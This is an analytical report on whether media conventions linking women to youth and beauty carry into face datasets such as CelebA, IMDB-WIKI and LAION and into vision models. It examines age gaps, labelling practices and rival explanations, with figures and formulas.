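# Whether visual media conventions of gender, youth and beauty pass into machine-learning training data and model outputs

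## What are the media conventions, and how could a machine pick them up?

A media convention is a recurring way of selecting, styling and framing people in published images, such as showing women who are young and wearing makeup. Writers on film, advertising and television have argued since the 1970s that many such conventions tie women's worth to youth and beauty, and men's to maturity and authority. Programs that recognise or generate images learn from very large image collections, and many of those images come from the same film, celebrity, advertising and news sources. The conventions may therefore pass into the training data and the programs' outputs. Testing this requires evidence about the images, the people who label or caption them, and the finished programs.

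### What the critics described

In *Gender Advertisements*, the sociologist Goffman (1976) arranged more than 300 press and advertising photographs into series, each meant to show one habit in how pictures present men and women. He called these habits "displays", meaning behaviour and appearance that indicate a person's standing, mood and intentions to onlookers.

Goffman named one series the feminine touch. In it, women's fingers trace the outline of an object, cradle it or stroke its surface rather than gripping it for practical use. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe one picture in which a woman's elegant hands present a glass perfume bottle. Another series shows what Goffman called function ranking, in which the man has the executive role when a man and a woman do something together. In one picture, a family builds a sandcastle, and the father pats the top into place while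 the mother, squeezed towards the right edge of the frame, helps the small son. Goffman grouped postures that lower the body or make it less ready to act under "the ritualization of subordination". Women and children are shown lying on beds and floors more often than men are, and women are shown shyly bending one knee far more often than men are.

None of this depends on the woman's age. Goffman mentioned youth almost in passing, when he remarked that women in posed commercial scenes are "slimmer, younger, taller, blonder" than women in most real ones. He added that portrait photographers routinely retouch the complexion, so the people in their pictures have smoother skin than real people do.

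Goffman's photographs are a good source for what media conventions look like, but they are poor evidence of how common those conventions are. He picked them at will from newspapers and magazines within reach, and he wrote that they represented neither real behaviour nor advertising in general. As safeguards, he included nearly every exception he came across and asked readers to imagine each picture with the sexes switched and notice whether it looked odd. Later researchers counted the displays he had described in larger samples of magazine advertisements. They found the feminine touch and subordinate postures fairly often, but function ranking very seldom.

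The essayist Susan Sontag argued in *The Double Standard of Aging* (1972) that society "allows" men to age without penalty in ways it refuses to women. She reasoned that people identify masculinity with competence and self-control, which men can keep as they age, but identify a woman's beauty with youthfulness. In her account, people therefore see lines on a man's face as "character", a record of having lived, but see lines on a woman's face as blemishes. In a passage that The Society Pages reprinted, Sontag said that women have one ideal, the girl, while men have two, the boy and the man. She took some of her examples from the cinema, which paired Audrey Hepburn with Cary Grant and Catherine Deneuve with Marcello Mastroianni, but seldom paired an older woman with a younger man except to tell the story of a failure.

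Researchers now use "the double standard of ageing" to mean that visible age lowers the value placed on women's appearance more than on men's. Sontag did not measure this pattern, but her claim is more specific than the complaint that older women are missing from the screen, because it concerns how people judge the older women who do appear.

In *The Beauty Myth*, Wolf wrote that the standard pairing on American television news in the 1980s was an older man, "lined and distinguished", beside a much younger and heavily made-up woman. Agents who recruited presenters filed test tapes under headings such as "Male Anchors: 40 to 50" and had no matching heading for women. Wolf also cited Christine Craft, a presenter who sued her former employer, Metromedia, in 1983. Craft said that the company had dismissed her as "too old, too unattractive, and not deferential to men", and claimed that 97 percent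 of news anchors over forty were men.

That last figure is a litigant's estimate, and Wolf's numbers need care anyway. The Swaddle's *Revisiting The Beauty Myth* cites a critical paper that judged 18 of the book's 23 statistics on anorexia inaccurate. The filing categories and the lawsuit are better evidence than the percentage because they show people in the industry acting on the convention.

### How large the gap is now

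The numbers for film are much firmer. Lauzen (2026), in *It's a Man's (Celluloid) World*, classified more than 1,900 characters in the 100 top-grossing films of 2025 in the United States. The ages of the major characters, meaning those who matter to the plot and appear in more than one scene, were as follows:

| Age of character | Share of major female characters | Share of major male characters |
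|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 13% | 7% |
| 20s | 28% | 12% |
| 30s | 32% | 22% |
| 40s | 15% | 29% |
| 50s | 10% | 21% |
| 60 and over | 2% | 8% |

The share of major female characters halves between their thirties and forties, while the share of major male characters is still rising. Of the major female characters, 28% were 40 or older, compared with 59% of the male ones. The pattern is also stable, with 17% of all speaking female characters in their forties in 2014 and 15% in 2025.

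The gap is wider in leading roles. The Annenberg Inclusion Initiative's *Hollywood Moves from Leading to Falling Behind on Gender Equality*, a 2026 brief from a research group at the University of Southern California, found that four of the top 100 films of 2025 had a woman of 45 or older as lead or co-lead. Twenty-four had a white man that age in such a role, and six had a man that age from an underrepresented racial or ethnic group. For 2024, the WIA Report's *Examining Gender Diversity Among Lead Actors in 2024's Highest-Earning Films* counted eight films led by a woman over 45 and 21 led by a man of similar age. The fall from eight to four is too small to call a trend, but older men led far more films than older women in both years.

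The two research groups differ slightly even on the share of women. Lauzen put women at 38% of speaking characters in 2025, while the Annenberg figure, in TheWrap's *Only One-Third of Speaking Roles in 2025's Top Films Were Women*, was 33.6%. The groups probably used slightly different lists of films and rules for counting a character. A difference of about four points is too small to cast doubt on an age gap of thirty points, but it would cast doubt on a gap of three.

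The Geena Davis Institute's *Twenty Years of Diverse Representation in Advertising* (2026) examined film advertisements that won or were shortlisted at the Cannes Lions, the industry's main awards, between 2006 and 2025. Women's share of prominent characters rose from 33.9% to 41.5% over that period, with a peak of 47.6% in 2021. In the 2025 advertisements, 10.9% of the men were 60 or older, compared with 7.9% of the women. This three-point gap was the only statistically significant difference between male and female characters among the demographic traits the Institute compared. The gap between men and women in nudity and objectification had narrowed, though women still appeared disproportionately in sexualised clothing.

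Prize-winning work may well be more careful than most advertising, and dividing ages at 60 would miss a drop at 40. An earlier Institute study of advertisements from 2006 onwards, which Netimperative summarised, found that women were mostly in their twenties, while men were spread across their twenties, thirties and forties. The convention is clearly strong in popular film, but its strength in recent advertising depends on which ages the researchers compare.

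### How a vision model is made

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour at each point. A vision model is a very long formula that turns this grid into an output such as a label or a score. The formula contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them on examples until the model produces the outputs its engineers want.

Developers first collect pictures, usually by copying them from the web. They then either pay annotators to label each picture or keep the caption that appeared beside it on its web page. Annotators choose labels from an annotation scheme, which consists of the labels they may apply and the rules for applying them. Next, software discards pictures that are broken, indecent, badly captioned or unattractive according to an automatic score. The image pool is the collection either before or after this filtering.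 Developers train a model on the pool, and people then use the model, often on pictures quite unlike those in the pool.

The simplest product is a classifier, a model that gives the probability $p$ that a label applies to a picture. During training the program compares $p$ with the annotator's answer and computes a penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if the annotator said yes} \\ -\log(1-p) & \text{if the annotator said no} \end{cases}$$

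Suppose the model gives $p = 0.9$ for "attractive". The penalty is about 0.1 if the annotator agreed and about 2.3 if not. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. The formula doesn't measure whether the annotator's answer was fair or whether the question had a correct answer, so a classifier trained on prejudiced labels gets its lowest average penalty by reproducing the prejudice.

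Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, trained such a classifier to predict the label "Attractive" in CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels. They shrank each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and used a network that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs. They froze every layer except the last, which they trained over ten passes through the pictures. This is a common way to reduce training, but it makes causes harder to trace because the frozen layers keep whatever they learned from ImageNet. Park and He also point out that high accuracy does not rule out bias. A model that matches the labels very well can match the gendered judgments in them equally well.

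Just before its last layer, a network of this kind has reduced the picture to a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Training arranges embeddings so that similar things lie close together. CLIP, a family of models that appears in nearly every later stage described in this report, extends the idea to words. Each CLIP model has two networks, one for images and one for text, which produce embeddings of the same length. Training on a batch of captioned pictures moves each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and farther from those of the other captions in the batch. A user can then classify a picture without further training by checking which of several sentences has the embedding nearest to the picture's.

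CLIP therefore has no annotation scheme. Its labels are the text that people on the web wrote next to pictures. If the word "beautiful" appears mostly with photographs of young women, the word's embedding will end up near the embeddings of those photographs.

An image generator works in the other direction, producing a picture from a text prompt. *Lookism* (Gulati, Lepri and Oliver, 2024) summarises the usual design, in which a text model such as CLIP converts the prompt into embeddings and then a second model, now commonly a diffusion model, makes the image. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the diffusion model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise it predicts until a picture remains.

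The prompt "a photo of a woman" doesn't specify age, make-up or pose, but the resulting picture must show a woman of some apparent age, with or without make-up, in some pose. An image generator fills in these details based on the pictures that accompanied similar words in its training data. If 70% of the pictures with such captions showed women under 40, a generator that copied its data faithfully would produce women under 40 about 70% of the time. Researchers call this a neutral prompt because it names a person or group without describing their appearance or character, and they use such prompts to reveal a model's defaults.

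### Where a convention could get in

Park and He write that appearance norms can enter a dataset through celebrity photography, editorial portraits and pictures that online platforms select. They give this as a reason to investigate. Whether it happens is a separate question at each of five stages.

Media conventions first enter the data through the choice of who is filmed or photographed. A dataset built from film publicity would have roughly the age pattern in Lauzen's table before engineers made any changes. Styling comes next, and it can add conventions even when the choice of people is perfectly balanced. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women of every age could still show the women retouched, made up and tilting their heads. A model trained on those images could learn to associate these cues with women.

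A machine could also pick up a convention from the list of labels used to annotate its training data. Wolf gives an example from outside computing, the case of Margarita St. Cross, a waitress whom the Playboy Club of New York dismissed. The club graded its waitresses on a four-step scale, from "a flawless beauty" at the top down to those who had lost their "Bunny Image". Ageing was an explicit ground for either of the two lowest grades. Men who did the same work there received no such grade. In machine-learning terms, the scale is an annotation scheme, and the double standard is built into it before anyone uses it. Labelling each face in a dataset as attractive or not, but never as authoritative or not, is a milder choice of the same type.

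Media conventions could also enter through the labels people give to images, which Gulati and colleagues were able to study separately from the choice of images. They had 2,748 people rate 462 portraits from two research databases, balanced between men and women. The raters gave higher attractiveness scores to younger faces and to women's faces, and higher intelligence scores to men's. Because the portraits were balanced by gender, the gender difference in scores cannot come from there being more of one sex in the set. Gulati and colleagues note that models often pick up the biases in the annotations they learn from.

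Media conventions could enter at one last point, when developers decide which images to keep. Some developers use an aesthetic predictor, a model that predicts how much people will like an image, and discard low-scoring images. If the people whose ratings trained the predictor preferred young women's faces, the filter would over-represent those faces even if the original pool was balanced.

### Three tests

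All five of these routes are plausible, but plausible routes are easy to describe. Showing that a convention has passed from media into a model requires three findings.

For a model to learn a convention from its data, the data must differ from the population in the direction of that convention. The relevant gap is the share of women who look under 40 minus the share of men who do, written $d$ for the data, $m$ for the model's output and $q$ for the real population. Among major film characters, $d$ is about 31 percentage points, since 72% of the women and 41% of the men are under 40. In the population, $q$ is close to zero or slightly negative, because women live longer. Film casts easily meet the condition, but they are not image pools, so the test has to be repeated on the pictures that developers use.

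The model must show the same departure, so that $m$ also lies above $q$. This departure must also follow the data, so $m$ should change with $d$ when everything else stays fixed. The best evidence comes from training the same model twice on differently composed pools. A weaker substitute is to check, across many occupations or traits, whether those with larger skew in the data also have larger skew in the output. The degree to which skew in the data predicts skew in the output is called bias transfer.

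For judgments of beauty the direction of the convention needs more careful wording. Women may well receive higher attractiveness scores than men on average, as they did from the raters in the study by Gulati and colleagues, and this does not contradict Sontag. Park and He make the point that more frequent praise is compatible with narrower conditions for earning it. Writing $A$ for the average score of a group, the double standard of ageing predicts

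$$A_{\text{young women}} - A_{\text{older women}} \; > \; A_{\text{young men}} - A_{\text{older men}}.$$

An audit that compared only the overall averages for women and men would miss this completely.

### Rival explanations

A skew in a model's output can have other sources, and more than one may be at work in the same result.

The skew may accurately reflect the world. Women in American advertisements of the 1970s had no hair on their legs, and Goffman took this as a fair record of how American women shaved. French advertisements also showed smooth legs, but he thought they were misleading because the practice was then more common in French advertising than among French women. Only information from outside the pictures could show which was accurate and which was conventional. The same applies to an image generator that draws young female lawyers. If women entered a profession recently,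 its female members really are younger, and the right value of $q$ for that profession is not zero.

The skew may also come from text. Image generators depend on language models trained on text that includes novels, gossip and beauty advice, which express the double standard in words. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a May 2023 reply from Google's chatbot Bard about the body it would choose. The reply expressed a beauty convention without any image, describing someone tall and slender, with long hair the colour of sunshine and deep blue eyes. To separate the influence of text from that of the image model, Dinkar and colleagues built two pipelines. One sent a short prompt straight to the image generator, while the other used a language model to expand the prompt into a description first.

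Measurement error is another possibility, and probably an underrated one. Researchers in this field almost never know the real age or gender of the people in the pictures. The film researchers at USC record the apparent age of each speaking character, according to the Annenberg Inclusion Initiative's *Age* page, and dataset audits rely on perceived gender, which an annotator or a classifier assigns from appearance. Make-up and retouching exist in part to lower apparent age. Relying on appearance is harmless for some purposes, since a model also has only appearance to work from. It becomes a problem when researchers use the same age-guessing software on both the training data and the model's output. If that software guessed women too young, it would raise $d$ and $m$ together, and the first two tests would appear to succeed even with no convention present. Studies of media now use such tools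 too. The Geena Davis Institute, for example, used machine learning to score feminine gender expression in recent advertisements.

Finally, developers' choices after training also affect the pictures. They may rewrite users' prompts or tune the model on pictures that customers liked. They may also add a negative prompt, a second text listing what the picture should avoid, which Dinkar and colleagues single out as one way developers actively maintain beauty norms. If a company's default negative prompt includes "ugly" or "wrinkled", its generator will produce smooth, young faces even if the training data is perfectly balanced. A researcher who sees only the finished pictures could easily mistake this for an effect of the training data.

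## Do the images used for training show women as younger than men?

Researchers have searched two kinds of image collection for the age gap seen in film casts. Face collections hold between ten thousand and about half a million pictures, and engineers use them to train and test programs that recognise people or estimate their age. Web-scale pools hold hundreds of millions of captioned pictures or more, and engineers train CLIP and image generators on such pools. The evidence on age is much better for the face collections, because some record people's dates of birth.

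### Where the face collections came from

Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, presented a test for programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. They took pictures from news articles on the web, used software to find faces in them and kept the faces they could name. That left 13,233 images of 5,749 people, most of whom appear only once. The pictures came from an earlier research project, Names and Faces in the News, according to Columbia University's page for a similar collection. Huang and colleagues wrote that the set "clearly has its own biases", such as its lack of extreme lighting and of faces in profile. According to the collection's web page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, it also includes relatively few women, very few children and very few people over 80.

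Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, in *IMDB-WIKI*, needed a very large number of faces with known ages. Actors were a convenient source because their birth dates are public. They took the 100,000 most popular actors on IMDb, a film and television database, and copied each one's date of birth, gender and pictures. They added profile pictures from Wikipedia and threw out every picture without a date. They then subtracted the date of birth from the date of the photograph, so nobody had to guess anyone's age. The result was 523,051 faces, 460,723 of them from IMDb. Most of the people in the collection were there because the film and television industry had cast them.

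*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) describes two more celebrity collections. CACD, the Cross-Age Celebrity Dataset, contains 163,446 pictures kept from Google searches for 2,000 celebrities by name and year, from "Emma Watson 2004" to "Emma Watson 2013". CelebV-HQ draws on the top ten YouTube videos for each celebrity on lists from Wikipedia.

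Two other collections, UTKFace and Adience, do not depend on their subjects being famous. UTKFace has more than 20,000 faces from across the web, aged 0 to 116. Adience has 26,580 photographs of 2,284 people, sorted into eight age groups, according to its data page, *Unfiltered faces for gender and age classification*. Eidinger, Enbar and Hassner, in *Age and Gender Estimation of Unfiltered Faces*, took the pictures from albums that phones had uploaded automatically to the photo site Flickr, before the owners had removed the bad ones. Many are blurred or badly lit, or show people looking away. They contrast these pictures with celebrity photographs from media websites, which tend to be sharp and posed.

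### How large the age gap is

Guilbeault and colleagues took 3,495 social categories from WordNet, a database of English words. The categories include occupations such as "doctor" and roles such as "neighbour". In August 2020 they searched Google Images for each one from new accounts with no search history, and saved the top 100 results. For 2,960 of the categories they also searched for the female and male versions, such as "female doctor" and "male doctor". The searches produced 657,035 images with faces.

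Software cropped each face, and three paid annotators assigned it a gender and one of seven age groups: 0–11, 12–17, 18–24, 25–34, 35–54, 55–74 and 75 or over. The researchers numbered the groups from one to seven and averaged the three answers. Women averaged 0.37 of an age group younger than men in the plain searches and 0.29 younger in the searches that named a gender. In pictures from Wikipedia articles, the gap was 0.71.

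These figures are in age groups rather than years, and the groups differ in width. The midpoint of the 18–24 group is about nine years below that of the 25–34 group, which is about 15 years below that of the 35–54 group. For most adults, a gap of 0.37 of a group is therefore roughly three to six years, and a gap of 0.71 is roughly six to eleven.

Most of the age gap remained when separate searches for women and men covered the same 2,960 categories. Searching this way largely removes differences in how often each gender appears in each category. The result therefore helps to rule out the explanation that women look younger overall only because they are pictured more often in junior roles, such as intern, and men in senior ones, such as chairman.

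Guilbeault and colleagues then made the same comparison in existing collections:

| Collection | Where the pictures came from | How the ages were obtained | How much younger the women were |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb part of IMDb-WIKI | Actors' profiles | Dates of birth and of photographs | 6.5 years |
| Wikipedia part of IMDb-WIKI | Biographical pages | Dates of birth and of photographs | 3.27 years |
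| CACD | Google searches for celebrities | Dates of birth and of photographs | 5.35 years |
| UTKFace | The web in general | Software, with a human check | 5.12 years |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | News sites | Software, with human checks | 0.84 of a step on a scale from baby to senior |
| YouTube Faces | Videos of celebrities | Software | 0.87 of a step on the same scale |
| Adience | Phone pictures on Flickr | Software, with human checks | 0.18 of an age group |

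CelebV-HQ records only whether a face looks young, and it labels 33% of the women as young but only 20% of the men. In all three collections with true ages, the most common age for women was in the twenties. The most common age for men was 40 in the IMDb pictures and 50 in CACD.

Every gap runs in the same direction. All are statistically significant, but this means little because even a gap of a few months would be significant in samples this large. The pictures are also not all independent. The IMDb pictures show about 20,000 people, so each person appears more than 20 times on average, and YouTube Faces shows people who are also in Labeled Faces in the Wild. The sizes of the gaps are more informative, and a gap of five or six years in average age is substantial.

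The five-year gap in CACD is more striking given how the celebrities were chosen. The dataset covers the 50 most popular celebrities for each year from 1951 to 1990. These are presumably birth years, since the pictures date from 2004 to 2013 and show people from their teens to their early sixties. So each birth year supplied the same number of people, and about half of the celebrities were women. The gap could hardly have arisen unless women were overrepresented among the youngest celebrities and men among the oldest.

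Adience has the smallest gap, at 0.18 of an age group. Neighbouring adult groups in that collection are mostly ten to twelve years apart, so the gap is about two years. This fits the idea that selecting pictures for publication widens the gap, since nobody selected the Adience pictures for publication. But the evidence is weak, because the albums may contain many children, who would dilute any gap among adults, and 2,284 people is a small sample.

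### Could the ages be wrong?

Make-up and retouching could have produced such a gap even if the women and men were the same age. Age-estimating software also performs unevenly across groups. *Analysis of Race and Gender Bias in Deep Age*, a 2020 paper, noted that neural networks had greatly improved age estimates but their results still differed by race and gender.

Celebrities' true ages answer most of this objection. In IMDb-WIKI and CACD, ages are calculated from dates, so make-up cannot affect them, and the women are still three to six and a half years younger than the men. Guilbeault and colleagues also gave their annotators faces of known age and found no difference in accuracy between women's and men's faces.

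Rothe and colleagues warned that they could not vouch for the ages, because some photographs carry the wrong date and many are stills from films that took a long time to make. Dating a still by the film's release would make the actor seem older than he or she was during filming. This would affect actors and actresses alike, so it would make the ages less accurate without creating a gap. Actresses may also understate their ages more often than actors do, which would widen the gap a little. Neither error could plausibly account for a gap of 6.5 years.

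True ages don't show how old people look in the images, and a model learns only from how they look. If retouching makes the average actress look five years younger and the average actor one year younger, the model learns from an age gap four years wider than the true one. The APPA-REAL dataset, described in ChaLearn's *Dataset description*, would suit a test of this because it has real ages, apparent ages and separate labels for make-up.

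Guilbeault and colleagues write in their main text that software estimated the ages in UTKFace and that CACD has true ages, but the caption to their main figure reverses this. The caption seems to be wrong, because AICIP, the group that distributes UTKFace, says that an algorithm called DEX estimated the ages and a human annotator checked them. The 5.12-year gap in UTKFace is therefore based on estimated ages, while the 5.35-year gap in CACD is based on true ages.

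UTKFace is meant to cover all sorts of people, but its ages come partly from DEX, an age-estimating program that Rothe and colleagues built and trained on the film stars in IMDb-WIKI. They balanced the ages in their training pictures so that DEX would work equally well at every age. Unless they also balanced women and men within each age, however, the young faces would still have been disproportionately female and the older ones disproportionately male. Where a face's age was unclear, the program could then lower its error by estimating a younger age for women. The human check in UTKFace would catch large errors of this kind, but probably not a bias of two or three years.

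### Show business and the working population

The celebrity collections may accurately reflect the ages of working actors. Lauzen's counts of film characters suggest that film and television employ younger women and older men, and a faithful sample of actors' photographs would have the same gap. Guilbeault and colleagues similarly think the celebrity results probably reflect forces within the entertainment industry, such as biased hiring and the objectification of women.

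Even if this explanation is right, the gap can still cause problems for a model. A collection that represents show business accurately can misrepresent the population, and an engineer who trains a program on IMDb-WIKI usually wants it to work on everybody. The pictures would still meet the first of the three tests, because the convention would have entered the data through casting.

The Google results for ordinary occupations are harder to explain through show business. Guilbeault and colleagues compared them with the ages of American workers in census and labour statistics. From 2009 onwards, women and men in the workforce showed no clear difference in age. Occupations with a larger share of women did not have younger workers either. The correlation between an occupation's share of women and its median age was −0.02 in 2012 and −0.05 in 2023, neither reliably different from zero.

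Ideally the comparison would go occupation by occupation, with the ages of female and male lawyers in one column and their pictures in the other. The official figures do not give age by gender in that detail. Guilbeault and colleagues therefore matched 867 of their categories to occupations in the census and grouped them into five broad industries, for which they had median ages from 2019 to 2023. They found the following:

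- In sales, women were older than men in every year of the official data, but the pictures showed men as older.
- In services and in production and transportation, the official data again had women as the older group every year, while the pictures had men.
- In natural resources and construction, women were older in two of the years, and the pictures showed men as older by more than in any year of the data.
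- In management, the pictures showed a larger gap than the official data did in any year.

In three of the five industries, the pictures reverse the real age difference between women and men rather than exaggerating it. Across industries, the ages in the pictures and in the official data had a correlation of only 0.13.

The comparison is rough. The researchers averaged the pictures within each occupation and then across occupations, which gives a rare job as much weight as a common one. The official median for an industry is calculated across individual workers, so common jobs influence it more. This difference in weighting could explain part of the disagreement. The industry figures also cannot show whether pictures of younger women are accurate for a profession that women entered recently.

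Google's results are the hundred pictures that its ranking program put first, so a developer who copied the whole web for training data would get a different mixture. The results are still relevant because the makers of CACD and UTKFace used search engines to find their pictures.

Guilbeault and colleagues also asked whether the age gap was wider in higher-status jobs, as it would be if the pictures showed men as more authoritative as well as older. They had 1,002 Americans rate the status of the 867 occupations and compared the ratings with the chance that men looked older than women in the pictures. The correlation was 0.08 for these ratings, 0.11 for both an official measure of prestige and median earnings, and 0.04 for the pay gap between men and women in the same occupation.

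The article's abstract calls the age gap "starkest" in occupations with higher status and earnings. The direction is right, but these correlations are very small. Squaring them shows that earnings account for about 1.2% of the variation in the age gap, and the pay gap for less than 0.2%. The tests for earnings and the pay gap also counted the same occupations once for each year from 2015 to 2022, although the pictures came from one set of searches. If each of the 753 occupations with earnings data were counted only once, a correlation of 0.11 would still be distinguishable from zero, but one of 0.04 would not. Guilbeault and colleagues report that their results held under many statistical controls, but an occupation's status or pay still barely helps predict the size of its age gap.

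These findings do not establish a cause. In Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault said the team first looked for a statistical relationship, before discussing bias, and that the explanation is "likely complex". The same study found that text from the web also associates women with youth, so cosmetics and camera filters cannot be the only reason.

### The web-scale pools

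Image generators need far more pictures for training than any face collection holds. The best-studied larger collections come from LAION, an organisation that publishes links to images with the captions found beside them. LAION-400M has about 400 million image-caption pairs, and LAION-5B has billions. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, trained it on parts of LAION-5B. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in 2023 after researchers found harmful content in it, and released a cleaned version in 2024.

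In *Facial Demography Analysis of the LAION Dataset*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2025) randomly sampled 500,000 links from the English part of the cleaned version of LAION. They found just over 37,000 faces and used FairFace software to estimate age, gender and race. White people and people aged 20 to 29 were heavily over-represented, and women over 30 were under-represented.

A year later, the same researchers extended this work in *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026). They sampled about a million links, half from the English part of the dataset and half from a part in other languages. Fewer than half of the links still led to the right image. In those images they found 79,902 faces of at least 48 by 48 pixels, and they estimated each person's age and gender with two separate programs, FairFace and DeepFace. The English half seems to be the sample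 from the earlier paper, so the new parts are the other languages and DeepFace.

FairFace's estimates showed women over-represented below the age of 30 and men above it. DeepFace's estimates, which tend to be older, showed the same pattern, but the dividing age was 40. This link between gender and age was the strongest consistent imbalance the researchers found between demographic groups, stronger than any involving race.

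Their measure of over-representation, called Ducher's $Z$, compares how often two traits occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Let $p_w$ be the share of faces that are women's, $p_a$ the share that fall in an age group, and $p_{wa}$ the share that are both. When the two occur together more often than chance predicts,

$$Z = \frac{p_{wa} - p_w p_a}{\min(p_w, p_a) - p_w p_a}.$$

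$Z$ is 0 if age and gender are unrelated and 1 if they overlap as much as possible. FairFace's estimates gave a $Z$ of 0.35 for women aged 20 to 29. FairFace classified about 40% of all faces as women's. If people in their twenties made up no more than about 40% of the faces, a $Z$ of 0.35 means that about 61% of the faces in that age group were women's.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues cite figures showing that DeepFace's age estimates are off by 4.65 years on average and that FairFace puts 60% of faces in the right age group. Random errors of this size would mostly blur the pattern. Errors that depend on gender would be more serious, and no birth dates are available here to check for them. The researchers warn that the two programs may share biases, and they call for a comparison with human labels or self-reported data.

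Some of the apparent age gap could come from errors in classifying gender. FairFace classified 57 to 61% of the faces as male, while DeepFace classified more than 70% of the same faces as male, so for about one face in ten, at least one program must have been wrong. If a program tends to misclassify women with short grey hair and no make-up as men, the women in the pool would appear younger than the men even if the two groups were the same age. The true celebrity ages make it likely that part of the LAION pattern is real, but they don't show how much.

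*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) describes PHASE, a sample of 18,889 captioned web images in which paid annotators recorded the age and gender of 35,347 people. Labeling a few thousand LAION faces in the same way would show whether the software's errors differ between older women and older men.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also measured facial expression, using a third program. Women were over-represented among the faces it classified as happy ($Z$ = 0.19), and men among those it classified as angry ($Z$ = 0.42). Its labels match human labels only about two-thirds of the time on its own test pictures, and it too may classify the same expression differently on women and men. If the result holds, the pool contains a convention about the expressions women and men show, as well as one about their ages.

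### Head counts and topics in LAION-400M

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled people in every image still available from the dataset, instead of in a sample. Software detected the people, and a classifier assigned each of them a perceived gender and a perceived race or ethnicity. Excluding very small figures left almost 200 million people in about 108 million images. About 42% were labelled as men and 35% as women, and the rest were unclear or overlapped with someone of another gender. Among people with a clear label, about 55% were men.

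These gender labels look more reliable than those in the LAION-5B sample. Two people checked 648 images by hand and found no case where the classifier had confused a man with a woman. Its mistakes included assigning a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. The overall shortage of women is fairly modest and much smaller than DeepFace's estimate for LAION-5B, although the two pools are not the same.

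Girrbach and colleagues did not label age, so their counts cannot show whether the women in LAION-400M are younger than the men. They did look at which subjects go with which groups, and found that the counts of women and men predict much of the gender skew in models trained on such data. For the subjects, a language model that can read images wrote a description of each person. A second program sorted the descriptions into topics, and the researchers scored each pairing of a group $i$ with a topic $t$ by

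$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,t) = \log \frac{P(i,t)}{P(i)\,P(t)}.$$

The score is zero if the topic is no more common in that group than elsewhere, and rises as the two occur together more often than chance predicts. The researchers condensed the 20 highest-scoring topics for each group into five keywords. For White women these were beauty pageants, pregnancy, BMX freestyle, flowers and surfing. For White men they were men's health, ice hockey, ageing, auto racing and management.

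One list has beauty pageants and the other has ageing and management, which is close to what Sontag would have predicted. But the score measures how exclusive a topic is to a group, not how common it is, so a topic with very few pictures can come first if nearly all of them show White women. This may be how BMX freestyle got onto the list. The descriptions also came from a model trained on similar pictures and text, and it may have mentioned age more readily when describing a man. Girrbach and colleagues instead take the lists as a sign that White people are the default in the pool, because broad topics such as ageing and pregnancy were linked to them, while other groups were linked to regional or religious ones.

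The contrast between beauty and seniority does not extend to the other groups, because ageing and management appeared as keywords only for White men. The keywords for Black men included basketball, football and assault or injury, and those for Middle Eastern men included weapons and the military. The keywords for Black women did include "skin/beauty", alongside gymnastics and poverty.

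## What did the people who labelled faces record as attractive?

Labels, like pictures, can carry a convention into a model. The most widely studied case is CelebA, the dataset on which Park and He trained their classifier. It contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, and each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels. Most of the labels describe something visible, such as "Eyeglasses", "Gray Hair" or "Wearing Lipstick". "Young" and "Heavy Makeup" are estimates, and "Attractive" is an opinion. No label records whether someone looks competent or authoritative, and "Wearing Necktie" is the closest to a sign of status.

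### Who applied the labels

The Hong Kong researchers who released CelebA in 2015 wrote only that a "professional labeling company" had labelled the images. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) points out that the CelebA researchers neither described the method nor estimated its accuracy. The fullest account is in *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017), which draws on about a dozen emails with one of CelebA's creators. The labellers were 50 paid men and women from mainland China, aged 20 to 30, and the project took three months.

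The same paper estimates that each labeller labelled about 70 pictures an hour, or nearly 50 labels a minute, and suggests that mistakes were inevitable. That estimate looks far too high. If 50 people shared 202,599 pictures equally, each had about 4,050. Over 90 eight-hour days, that is fewer than six pictures an hour, or about four labels a minute. The higher speed would make sense only if about a dozen people had labelled each picture, and the paper doesn't say they did.

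The labellers' age may matter more than their speed. According to a review of facial attraction research cited in the paper, older people prefer older faces. Nobody over 30 labelled CelebA, so some of the preference for youth in its labels may come from the labellers' age rather than from the media. But their age alone would not explain a steeper penalty for older women than for older men.

Researchers later used CelebA's "Attractive" label for purposes that had little to do with beauty. *Fairness GAN* (2018) treats it as the outcome of a decision about a person, with gender as the characteristic that should not affect that decision. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness in machine learning and found CelebA in 16. Only six datasets appeared more often, and all six contain tables of data rather than images.

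### How often women and men received the label

*Through a fair looking-glass* (Rajabi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in the 182,599 pictures used for training, 67.91% of the women's pictures were labelled "Attractive", compared with 27.93% of the men's.

Rajabi and colleagues describe this as a bias against men. They built a program that slightly alters each picture so that whether a classifier labels the face attractive no longer depends on gender. Removing that dependence would be a reasonable goal if the only problem were that women get the label too often, but a double standard of ageing could remain even if men and women got the label at equal rates.

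The gap of 40 percentage points has at least two possible sources, and the rates alone are not enough to tell them apart. The labellers may have judged women's faces more favourably, as raters did in a study by Gulati and colleagues that used a balanced set of portraits. The women in the pictures may also have been younger and more carefully styled than the men, as the age gaps in other celebrity collections suggest. In that case, the convention entered the data through the choice of pictures, and labellers with no gender preference would still have produced unequal rates.

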